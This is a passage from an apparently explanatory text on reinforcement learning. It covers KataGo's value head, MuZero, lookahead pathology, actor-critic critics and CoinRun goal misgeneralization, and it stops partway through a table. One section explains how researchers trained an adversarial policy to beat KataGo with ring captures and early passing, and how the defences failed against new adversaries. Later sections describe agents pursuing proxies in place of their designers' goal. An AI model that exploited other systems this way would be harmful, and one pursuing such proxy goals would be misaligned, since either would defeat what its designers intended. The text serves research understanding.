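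KataGo makes a related set of predictions. Its network estimates who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, from −1 for the opponent to +1 for the player to move. Adding these estimates and adjusting for komi gives an expected margin. Wu introduced the ownership and score predictions to speed up learning, since a lost game alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. In a two-day test, training without them took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

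### Distributions of returns

The expected margin is not enough to work out the chance of winning. If KataGo's expected margin is +2, it may be certain to win by 2 points, or it may have an even chance of winning by 22 or losing by 18. Its chance of winning is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. Calculating the chance of winning requires the probabilities of the different margins.

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos developed in a 2017 paper, extends this idea to other tasks. A distributional critic predicts how likely each possible return is, and an ordinary critic predicts only the average. If p(g) is the predicted probability of a return g, the expected utility for any function U of the return is

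$$\sum_g p(g)\,U(g).$$

When U(g) = g, this is the ordinary value. A designer who wanted a more cautious agent could choose a U that rises steeply for low returns and flattens for high ones.

We can apply new weights to successor features, but they give only averages. We can score a return distribution with any function of the return, but it does not show which features produced that return. For example, we could use KataGo's ownership estimates to predict how many points it will hold in one corner, but we could not get this from its distribution of margins.

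A return distribution also describes what happens under a particular policy. If a designer makes U more cautious, the agent may play more safely later, and the old distribution will then overstate the agent's risks. The agent has to predict its later choices under the new utility, either by learning from new experience or by searching ahead.

### Which parts could serve as a fixed objective

Lc0's values for a win, a draw and a loss pass the learning test because new information about a position doesn't change them. Its probabilities for those outcomes fail the test because they are forecasts, which should change with new information. Contempt belongs with the probabilities, since a user who learns that the opponent is stronger than expected has good reason to change it.

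KataGo's term for winning also passes. The term that depends on $x_0$ passes only within a single search, because the program resets $x_0$ before the next move. This term also complicates the error test. If the network overestimates the margin by 20 points, the final score will reveal the error. But the utility function uses the predicted margin, so the resulting change in how much risk the engine takes is not a mistake by that function's standard. Fixing $x_0$ at zero would remove the problem, but a few points would then make less difference to the engine's utility when it is far ahead or far behind.

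The computation test is harder to pass in games against much weaker opponents. A project description on Ecosyste.ms covers a version of Lc0 for games in which the engine starts without a piece. With the standard search, the engine apparently stopped getting stronger after about 1,000 nodes when it started without its queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. The engine can win from so far behind only if its opponent makes mistakes. A longer search finds better replies for the opponent, so the engine's predictions stop including those mistakes.

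The modified search stops updating its model of the opponent's play after a set number of nodes but keeps improving the engine's own moves. Its developers report that this version always gets stronger with more nodes, which fits the caution from the grid world that computation can't make up for a mistaken model. A win was worth the same in both versions. Under the standard search, more computation moved the engine towards the best moves against a perfect opponent, which were not the moves most likely to beat its actual opponent.

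## KataGo's blind spot and MuZero's learned model: limits to what more search corrects

A tree search can correct a wrong score from the value head if it reaches the end of the game, or later positions that the value head scores accurately. How much searching this takes depends on the error. The Go engine KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring, and it can lose games because of this even with ten million visits per move. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model of the game instead of the rules, so extra search cannot correct a mistake in the model.

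### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Whenever its tree search reached a position with KataGo to move, it ran KataGo's network and picked a reply from KataGo's policy. This required the ability to run the network on arbitrary positions, but not access to its weights. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo without search. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger versions and then to ones that searched more.

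The first adversary exploited KataGo's early passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind under the scoring rules it was set to use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary.

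This adversary attacks rings of connected stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The table gives its results against KataGo without the restriction on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
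|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be explained that way.

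The adversary makes only 600 visits per move and loses to amateurs, so it does not win by playing better Go. Its method does not depend on a special sequence of moves either, since an expert player on the team learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server.

### What the value head predicted

In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. Its estimate was 91% at move 248 and less than 1% at its next turn. The estimate was back above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, at 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. These swings probably depended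 on whether the search happened to find the capture.

In another game on the same page, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time until move 189. The page's commentary suggests that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move.

KataGo's value head forecasts games in which KataGo plays both sides. Later training suggests that its score of 99% was wrong even for those games, where the opponent has the same blind spot, and not only for games against this adversary. From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which such an attack was under way, and the original adversary won fewer and fewer games against the new networks. If the old forecasts had been right about self-play, training on those games would have corrected little in the value head. The evidence is indirect, because training also changed the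 policy.

### How much search the positions need

The loss rate could have fallen for reasons other than search improving KataGo's judgement of rings. The adversary's search assumes that KataGo plays directly from its policy, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also have formed fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. They then varied the number of visits and recorded which move KataGo ranked first.

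| Visits | Correct move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the games) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search helps here, but not every increase improves KataGo's choice of move. In one game, it ranked a correct move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a correct one again at 250,000.

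Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the later, stronger adversary while using a million visits per move. When they gave KataGo a billion visits to find a correct move, it chose a losing move in all five.

Part of the reason is that the adversary had trained against opponents that searched more. In games against the earlier version, the deciding mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games where KataGo used ten million visits and lost to the later version, the average was 8.4. If ten moves looked plausible at each turn, there would be 100 million ways to play the next eight moves.

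KataGo's search selects moves much as AlphaZero's does, which helps explain the delay. If the value head scores the ring as safe, moves that leave it in danger have high average values, and the search tends not to explore far into the sequence that ends in the ring's capture.

### Defended networks

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own, which adds positions with rings to its training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training a network to beat the latest adversary and training a new adversary to beat the network. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that a convolutional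 network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings.

| Defended network | Attack | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary of the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
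| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% figure comes from *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the same website, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues. All three defences made attacks harder, and more search lowered the adversary's success wherever the table gives two figures. But none of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary. Training usually protected a network against the attacks used in its training, but a slightly different ring could still beat it.

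The transformer also loses, so convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is another likely cause, because a program may explore too little when its only opponent plays the same way it does. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would evaluate rings correctly.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers trained this network and a purely convolutional one on the same human games, then had both play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of 720 games and the mixed network in 24%. But the adversary was fixed, and KataGo's defended networks also passed a test against a fixed adversary before new adversaries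 beat them.

### Why these positions count as errors

As with AlphaZero, if the value head were KataGo's utility function, these results would contain no error to explain. Rating a doomed ring at 99% is a mistake only by the rules of Go. KataGo's utility formula also counts the margin in points, but this doesn't justify the rating, because the game records in *Cyclic attack* show that KataGo often lost by more than 100 points.

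KataGo also behaves more like a system that aims to win than one that likes rings. When its search finds the capture, its estimate falls, and with more visits it more often chooses the move that saves the game.

However, knowing that search converges on winning in the long run may be of little help in predicting what an engine does. Wang and colleagues accept that unlimited search would never make a mistake, which is essentially Gwern's point about AlphaZero. Yet KataGo still lost 72% of its games with ten million visits, about 2,400 times as much search as with 4,096. In these positions, Turner's description is more useful for predicting KataGo's next move, because the learned evaluator largely determines it.

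The results are less informative about ordinary games, because large rings rarely arise unless an opponent aims for them. In other positions, KataGo's value head is accurate enough for it to beat the best human players.

### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

More search usually helped KataGo, although slowly. But around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, searching deeper with minimax makes the choice of move less reliable, even though the evaluator is no worse at greater depth. This is called lookahead pathology.

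A simple model shows how this can happen. Every position offers two moves with independent outcomes, and the player to move is winning if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If 61.8% of positions at one depth are wins for the player to move, the share is the same at every depth. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10% of won positions and 10% of lost ones, and a minimax search uses it to score the positions at the bottom of the tree.

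| Depth of search, in moves | Chance of misjudging the position at the top |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

In the first step, both moves from a lost position lead to wins for the opponent. The position looks won if the evaluator misjudges either one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In a won position, the chance of a mistake falls to about 7%, because a single error often makes no difference. Weighting these by how common each kind of position is gives an overall error rate of 0.382 × 19% + 0.618 × 7.1%, or 11.7%. Minimax uses each estimate as if it were exact, so it passes errors that make a move look better than it is up the tree along with good moves.

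Most real games differ from this model in ways that make the effect less likely. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar outcomes, and evaluators often become more accurate towards the end of the game. A search that reaches the end also replaces estimates with actual results. Still, *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (Nau et al., 2010) reports that the effect occurs in some situations in chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

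Monte Carlo search can also choose worse moves when it searches more, even though it averages scores instead of passing up the best one. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, by Khoi Nguyen and Raghuram Ramanujan, constructs a family of games in which this can happen to UCT, the search behind the convergence proofs for AlphaZero's method. The result is compatible with eventual convergence, since a search can get worse for a long time before it gets better. The games are synthetic, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is in Go or chess.

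The adversary that beat KataGo may be a practical example of a related problem. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. More visits did not help and may have hurt. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that its strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that the adversary plans as if KataGo does not search. If so, a longer search makes it better prepared for an opponent it isn't playing, as happened with the version of Lc0 that starts without a piece.

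### How MuZero searches without the rules

AlphaZero is given the rules of its games, so its search can work out exactly which position follows from a move and whether the game is over. In *Nature* in 2020, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described MuZero, which they designed for problems where the program has no rules to look up. MuZero learned to play Atari video games from the screen, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it in Go.

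MuZero uses three learned functions. The first, h, turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, g, takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third, f, returns a policy and a value for a hidden state:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

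The superscript k counts imagined steps from the present. The search otherwise resembles AlphaZero's. If a visit follows a line of l actions and stops at a new hidden state, it passes back to the root the score

$$r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l.$$

Every r and v in this sum is an output of the network.

In training, MuZero feeds the actions from a stretch of recorded play into its dynamics function g for five steps. The loss penalises errors in the predicted rewards, values and policy, with the search's visit counts as the policy target. No term requires a hidden state to resemble the real position or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. The model can leave out anything that does not help predict these three quantities.

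In board games, where the only reward comes at the end, MuZero's training omits reward prediction, and the value function predicts the result. The search checks which moves are legal in the current position, but not in the simulated positions that follow. A simulated line can even continue past checkmate. The network has to learn to give illegal moves little probability and to keep the value constant after the game ends.

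In the small tree, AlphaZero's value head gave move A a score of 0.6, although Black could reply with checkmate. AlphaZero's search corrected this mistake when it found the mate, which scores −1 under the rules. MuZero's search would instead use its network's value for the hidden state after the reply. If that value were about −1, the search would correct the mistake in the same way. If the network returned 0.6 for that state and every state after it, A's average would stay at 0.6 after any number of visits.

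MuZero's results in Go show that a learned model can be good enough for this not to matter much. Its strength kept rising with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari games, the benefit of more search was smaller and levelled off at around 100 visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model might be less accurate there.

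### Models that are right about value

MuZero's model has to predict value correctly, but it can be wrong about much else. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Christopher Grimm, André Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, a single Bellman update, $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$, is the result of putting v in place of the value function on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it has its own update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every π and v in those sets.

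Suppose pulling a lever leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Under the agent's current policy, the red room is worth 10 and the blue room 0. A model in which the lever always leads to a grey room worth 5 gives the lever the right value, although no grey room exists. The agent then learns to open a safe in the blue room, which raises that room's value to 8. The lever is now worth 9, but the model, which was equivalent for the old policy, still gives it a value of 5.

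Grimm and colleagues show that adding more policies and functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. The following year, they relaxed the requirement so that a model only has to produce the correct value function for each policy. If it does so for every deterministic policy, planning with it finds an optimal policy for the real environment, even if the model omits many details of that environment. They interpret MuZero's training as approximately seeking such a model.

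MuZero learns from games played by its own recent policies, so its training doesn't ensure that its model is accurate for very different ones. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues found that the model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those that had produced its training data, which limited how much planning could improve on the learned policy. They also found that the learned policy reduces this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

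An invented example shows how this protection can wear off. An agent in a video game can walk around a pit or jump over it. Walking is worth 0.5, and the model predicts this correctly. Jumping is fatal and worth 0, but the agent has almost never tried it, and the model predicts 0.8. The policy gives walking a probability of 99% and jumping 1%. The search uses AlphaZero's selection rule with $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$ and a starting average value of 0 for any action it has not yet tried.

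| Total visits | Visits to walking | Visits to jumping | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | Walk |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | Walk |
| 1,000 | 811 | 189 | Walk |
| 2,000 | 811 | 1,189 | Jump |
| 10,000 | 811 | 9,189 | Jump |

For the first 811 visits, the policy keeps the search from trying the jump. Then the exploration bonus for jumping becomes large enough for the search to try it, the model returns 0.8, and nearly all further visits go to jumping. The agent walks if it has time for 1,000 visits, but jumps and dies if it has time for 2,000. A search with the real rules would have found that jumping is worth 0 and gone back to walking.

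### The three tests with an imperfect search

KataGo's reward for winning passes the learning test and the error test for the same reasons as AlphaZero's. The result of the computation test is less clear. In most of the ten positions that Wang and colleagues examined, more visits led KataGo to the winning move, but in the five harder positions, a billion visits did not. The reward therefore passes if the test is about where search eventually leads, but an engine with a realistic amount of time may stop long before it gets there.

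MuZero receives a reward from the game, and its model predicts a reward during search. We could call either one MuZero's reward. The reward from the game passes both the learning test and the error test. The predicted reward fails the learning test because training changes it whenever an action yields more or less reward than expected. It also fails the error test, because if the model's predictions were the final standard, the predicted reward of 0.8 for jumping could not be wrong.

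But the model's predictions determine which plan more search favors. In the pit example, longer search moves the agent towards the highest return in the model and away from the highest return in the game. The actual reward then fails the computation test, and the only objective that passes it, the return in the model, fails the other two. The two objectives recommend the same action when the model is accurate enough about the plans that the search compares, as it seems to have been in Go. When the model isn't accurate enough, the agent has to act in the game to find out what a plan really returns. If it jumps and receives 0, training can lower the prediction of 0.8, which more visits during search could not do.

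## Actor-critic agents and the CoinRun experiment

AlphaZero, KataGo and MuZero all use a value head while they choose a move. Many other agents don't search. Their actor picks each action in a single pass through a network, and the critic matters only during training, in one of two ways. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, it provides a standard for judging how well an action turned out. In methods such as DDPG and SAC, the actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly, so the critic looks much more like the actor's goal. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, however, the actor went past the point to which its critic gave the highest value.

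### The critic as a baseline

A policy-gradient method runs the policy for some episodes and then adjusts the policy's weights θ. For each action a that the agent took in a state s, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the direction of weight change that makes that action more probable. The method moves the weights in this direction in proportion to the return that followed, so a return of 8 strengthens an action more than a return of 5.

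These steps are noisy, because a return also depends on luck and on everything the agent did later. Most methods reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return, usually the critic's estimate of V(s). The size of the step then depends on how much better the return was than the critic's forecast. This does not change the average step, as three lines of algebra show:

$$
\begin{aligned}
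\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr] &= b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} \\
&= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line expands the average and the gradient of the logarithm. In the second, the probabilities cancel. The third holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove a more general version in which the baseline can depend on all earlier states and actions.

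For example, suppose an agent has two actions, one that always returns 8 and one that always returns 5. Its policy has a single weight and currently gives each action a probability of 1/2. The gradient is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second.

| Baseline | Step after the first action | Step after the second action | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −2.5 | +0.75 |
| 6.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
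| 100 | −46 | +47.5 | +0.75 |

The average step always moves the policy towards the better action. With a baseline of 6.5, the true value under this policy, the noise disappears. A baseline of 100 is far too high as a forecast and makes the individual steps very large, but they still average 0.75. A critic used as a baseline can't be the goal the policy is moving towards, because any constant could replace it without changing the average direction of learning.

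Noise still matters in practice, because an agent learns from a limited number of episodes. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined the critics of agents learning to control simulated robots. The critics fitted their training targets well, but those targets were built partly from the critics' own earlier estimates. On a two-legged walking task, the critic's scores differed from the true values by about 50%. A baseline fitted to five million samples from the current policy reduced the noise much more than the critics did. Still, agents with these inaccurate critics earned almost ten times as much reward as agents without any baseline.

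That study is eight years old, but later work found similar problems. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) report that value networks still fit actual returns poorly. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the critic and searches for one that fits better. This led to policies with higher returns, so a more accurate critic helps, even though the policy isn't trained to reach the critic's highest scores.

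### How bootstrapping lets errors in

The derivation covers only the score that the method subtracts. PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, also uses the critic in a second place. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to learn from short stretches of play while limiting how much each batch of experience can change the policy. If a stretch ends at step T, before the episode is over, the critic's score for the last state stands in for all the later rewards. With $r_t$ as the reward for step t, the simplest estimate of the advantage is

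$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_{T-1} + \gamma^{T-t} V(s_T) - V(s_t).$$

The last term, $V(s_t)$, is a baseline and averages out, but $V(s_T)$ does not, because the final state depends on the action being evaluated. If the critic overestimates the value of the states that an action leads to, PPO will reinforce that action too much.

In practice, PPO usually relies on the critic at every later step as well. The method from the 2015 paper adds up the critic's errors from one step to the next:

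$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1 and the episode runs to its end, the critic's later scores cancel, and the estimate is the actual return minus a baseline. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the next reward and the critic's score for the next state. In the example with returns of 8 and 5, if the critic gives the state after the second action a score of 9, the average step at λ = 0 becomes −0.25, and the policy moves towards the worse action until the critic improves.

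Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. They also pointed out that each δ is a shaped reward, meaning the original reward plus a bonus, with the critic as the potential. Normally the bonuses are discounted by γ and cancel along a path, so they don't change which action is best. But this sum uses the steeper discount γλ, so the bonuses no longer cancel, and an inaccurate critic can change which action looks best.

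The CoinRun agents used γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so a reward that arrives 50 steps after an action directly contributes about 7% of its size to that action's credit, whereas discounting alone would leave 95%. The rest of the credit must come through the critic's scores for the states in between. A PPO critic is therefore more than a harmless baseline, but it still influences training as a forecast of reward.

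### Training the actor to raise the critic's score

The best case for treating a critic as a target comes from methods for continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints. A robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 possible actions, and fine control needs far more. An agent can't score them all at every step. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, instead trained an actor μ, with weights φ, to output a good action directly. Their method, deep deterministic policy gradient or DDPG, learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including walking and driving. It updates the actor in the direction

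$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\phi(s)}\; \nabla_\phi\, \mu_\phi(s)\Bigr].$$

The first factor measures how the critic's score would change if the action changed slightly. The second measures how the action depends on the actor's weights. If the critic gives a higher score to more force at the knee, the update makes the actor apply more force there.

Reward does not appear in this formula and affects the actor only through the critic. Training moves the critic's Q(s,a) towards the reward plus the discounted score of the next state and action. To keep this target steady, DDPG computes it with slowly changing copies of the actor and critic.

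Soft actor-critic (SAC), introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), also trains the actor on the critic's scores, but it adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the bonus encourages exploration and makes the objective easier to optimize. In the version that *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) describes, the actor learns to pick actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If there were only two actions, with scores of 1 and 0, it would pick them 73% and 27% of the time. The critic's training target also includes the bonus for later actions, so its scores reflect the policy's expected future randomness as well as expected reward.

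A DDPG actor trained for long enough against a frozen critic would tend to settle on actions that the critic scores highly, whether or not any reward followed. In this sense, the critic's score is the actor's target, but DDPG keeps correcting the critic with new rewards, so this target changes during training.

DDPG dates from 2015 and SAC from 2018, but both are still relevant. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) presents DDPG as a practical way to learn continuous control.

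### Why these critics overestimate

An actor that selects for high critic scores also selects for scores that are too high by mistake. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and the critic's score for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The chance that at least one score is 6 is 3/4. If the actor picks the action with the higher score, that score averages 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5, which is 0.5 too high even though the errors for each action average zero.

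Bootstrapping can make this worse. The critic uses its score for the actor's next action as part of its training target, so the extra 0.5 spreads to earlier states. The actor also becomes more likely to take a bad action that has a high score, and the critic may overrate that action again at the next update.

Researchers already knew about this problem in agents that choose from a short list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that it also affects actors like DDPG's. They proved that a small enough update to the actor leads to overestimation if the critic's scores are not already too low on average. They then trained DDPG on two simulated robots for a million steps and found that the critic's average score over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes. Lillicrap and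 colleagues had found that the critic's scores were accurate on simple tasks and less accurate on harder ones, though DDPG could still learn good policies on the harder tasks.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed using two critics and taking the lower of their scores as the training target. In the example with two actions worth 5, if the critics' errors are independent and the actor follows the first critic, the average target falls from 5.5 to 4.75. This is slightly too low, but an actor tends to avoid underrated actions, so the error is less likely to spread. Their algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor less often than the critics and smooths the target over similar actions. It outperformed earlier methods on every task they tested.

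Later work, including *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), addressed the underestimation that this remedy can cause. Overestimation remains a concern with plain DDPG, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) still lists it as one of the algorithm's weaknesses.

Like KataGo's scores for doomed rings, these scores are too high only when compared with something outside the critic, in this case the return.

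### Turner's argument that reward shapes the policy

The critic gets its standard from the reward, but Alex Turner argues that this does not imply that an agent trained with a policy-gradient method such as PPO pursues reward. In his view, reward mainly changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not represent reward at all.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot has come to care about clean rooms and later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

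The update formula supports part of this argument. Reward enters it only as a multiplier on changes to the policy, and PPO does not require the policy network to receive the reward as an input. But the formula does not show what the resulting network will pursue in a new situation, which could still be reward.

Turner also questions the use of convergence theorems, which show that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward if the agent tries every action often enough. But people avoid addictive drugs partly by never trying them, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

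The main reply is that training favors whatever earns the most reward. A policy that aimed at reward itself would do well in every training situation, while one that aimed at a substitute would do worse wherever pursuing the substitute earned less reward. Turner answers that training equally favors aiming at anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward, so training favors neither. He compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about many other things.

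The reply is stronger when training is varied, because fewer substitutes then always accompany the reward. Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, and that some agents may come to value reward to some degree. How much variety is needed to rule out a particular substitute is an empirical question, and CoinRun provides a simple test.

### A coin that was always at the right-hand end

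In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The actor and critic shared most of one network, which took only the current screen as input and had no memory of earlier ones.

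The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, since the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than what its designers had rewarded. In a capability failure, the agent would instead have died or got stuck.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have. They may therefore have learned a weak interest in the coin, but not enough to make most of them turn aside for it.

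To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues recorded its scores for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The scores were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the score highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. These maps are weaker evidence, because they sometimes highlighted enemies and saws too, and the researchers could not easily tell whether a highlighted part raised or lowered the score.

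They then made the end wall passable. If the actor had been seeking the critic's highest score, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's score peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent kept going right. The critic seemed to have learned to value the wall, and the actor to go right.

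Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic generalize differently. This is less surprising for PPO than it would be for DDPG. PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted, and in this version of CoinRun those were nearly always moves to the right. The agent also never had to choose between stopping at the wall and passing through it during training, because the episode ended when it got the coin. Training therefore never tested the actor's behaviour or the critic's score beyond the wall against a reward.

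The experiment shows that training on the right reward function can produce an agent that does not pursue what that function rewards. This supports Turner's view that an agent can learn to pursue something that is only correlated with the reward. The experiment doesn't settle whether agents ever seek the reward signal itself, because an agent that collected every coin could be seeking either the coins or the reward for collecting them.

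### Keys the agent did not need

Langosco and colleagues tested a second game, in which an agent finds keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could lead to a reward, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

The agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The detour delayed its reward, which lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

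This resembles the three-state problem, where an agent that received value as reward stayed in the state that was only a means to the reward. With five keys and ten chests, each key is worth nearly as much as opening a chest. With ten keys and five chests, the sixth key is worth nothing. Opening a chest earns the same reward in both cases. The agent behaved as if a key had kept its old value, even though the number of chests had changed. But the researchers did not report the critic's scores for this game, so we don't know whether the critic made the same mistake.

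Two maze experiments show that the substitute need not be a place or a useful object. In one, a mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In the other, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape and not colour.

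### False belief or different preference

The critic in CoinRun gave a high score to a wall with no coin beside it. The score might have reflected a false belief that the wall brings reward, or a preference for the wall itself. The table gives three descriptions of an agent that scores the wall at 10.

| Description | Value of reaching the wall for its own sake | Expected reward at the wall | Score |
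|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0 | 10 | 10 |
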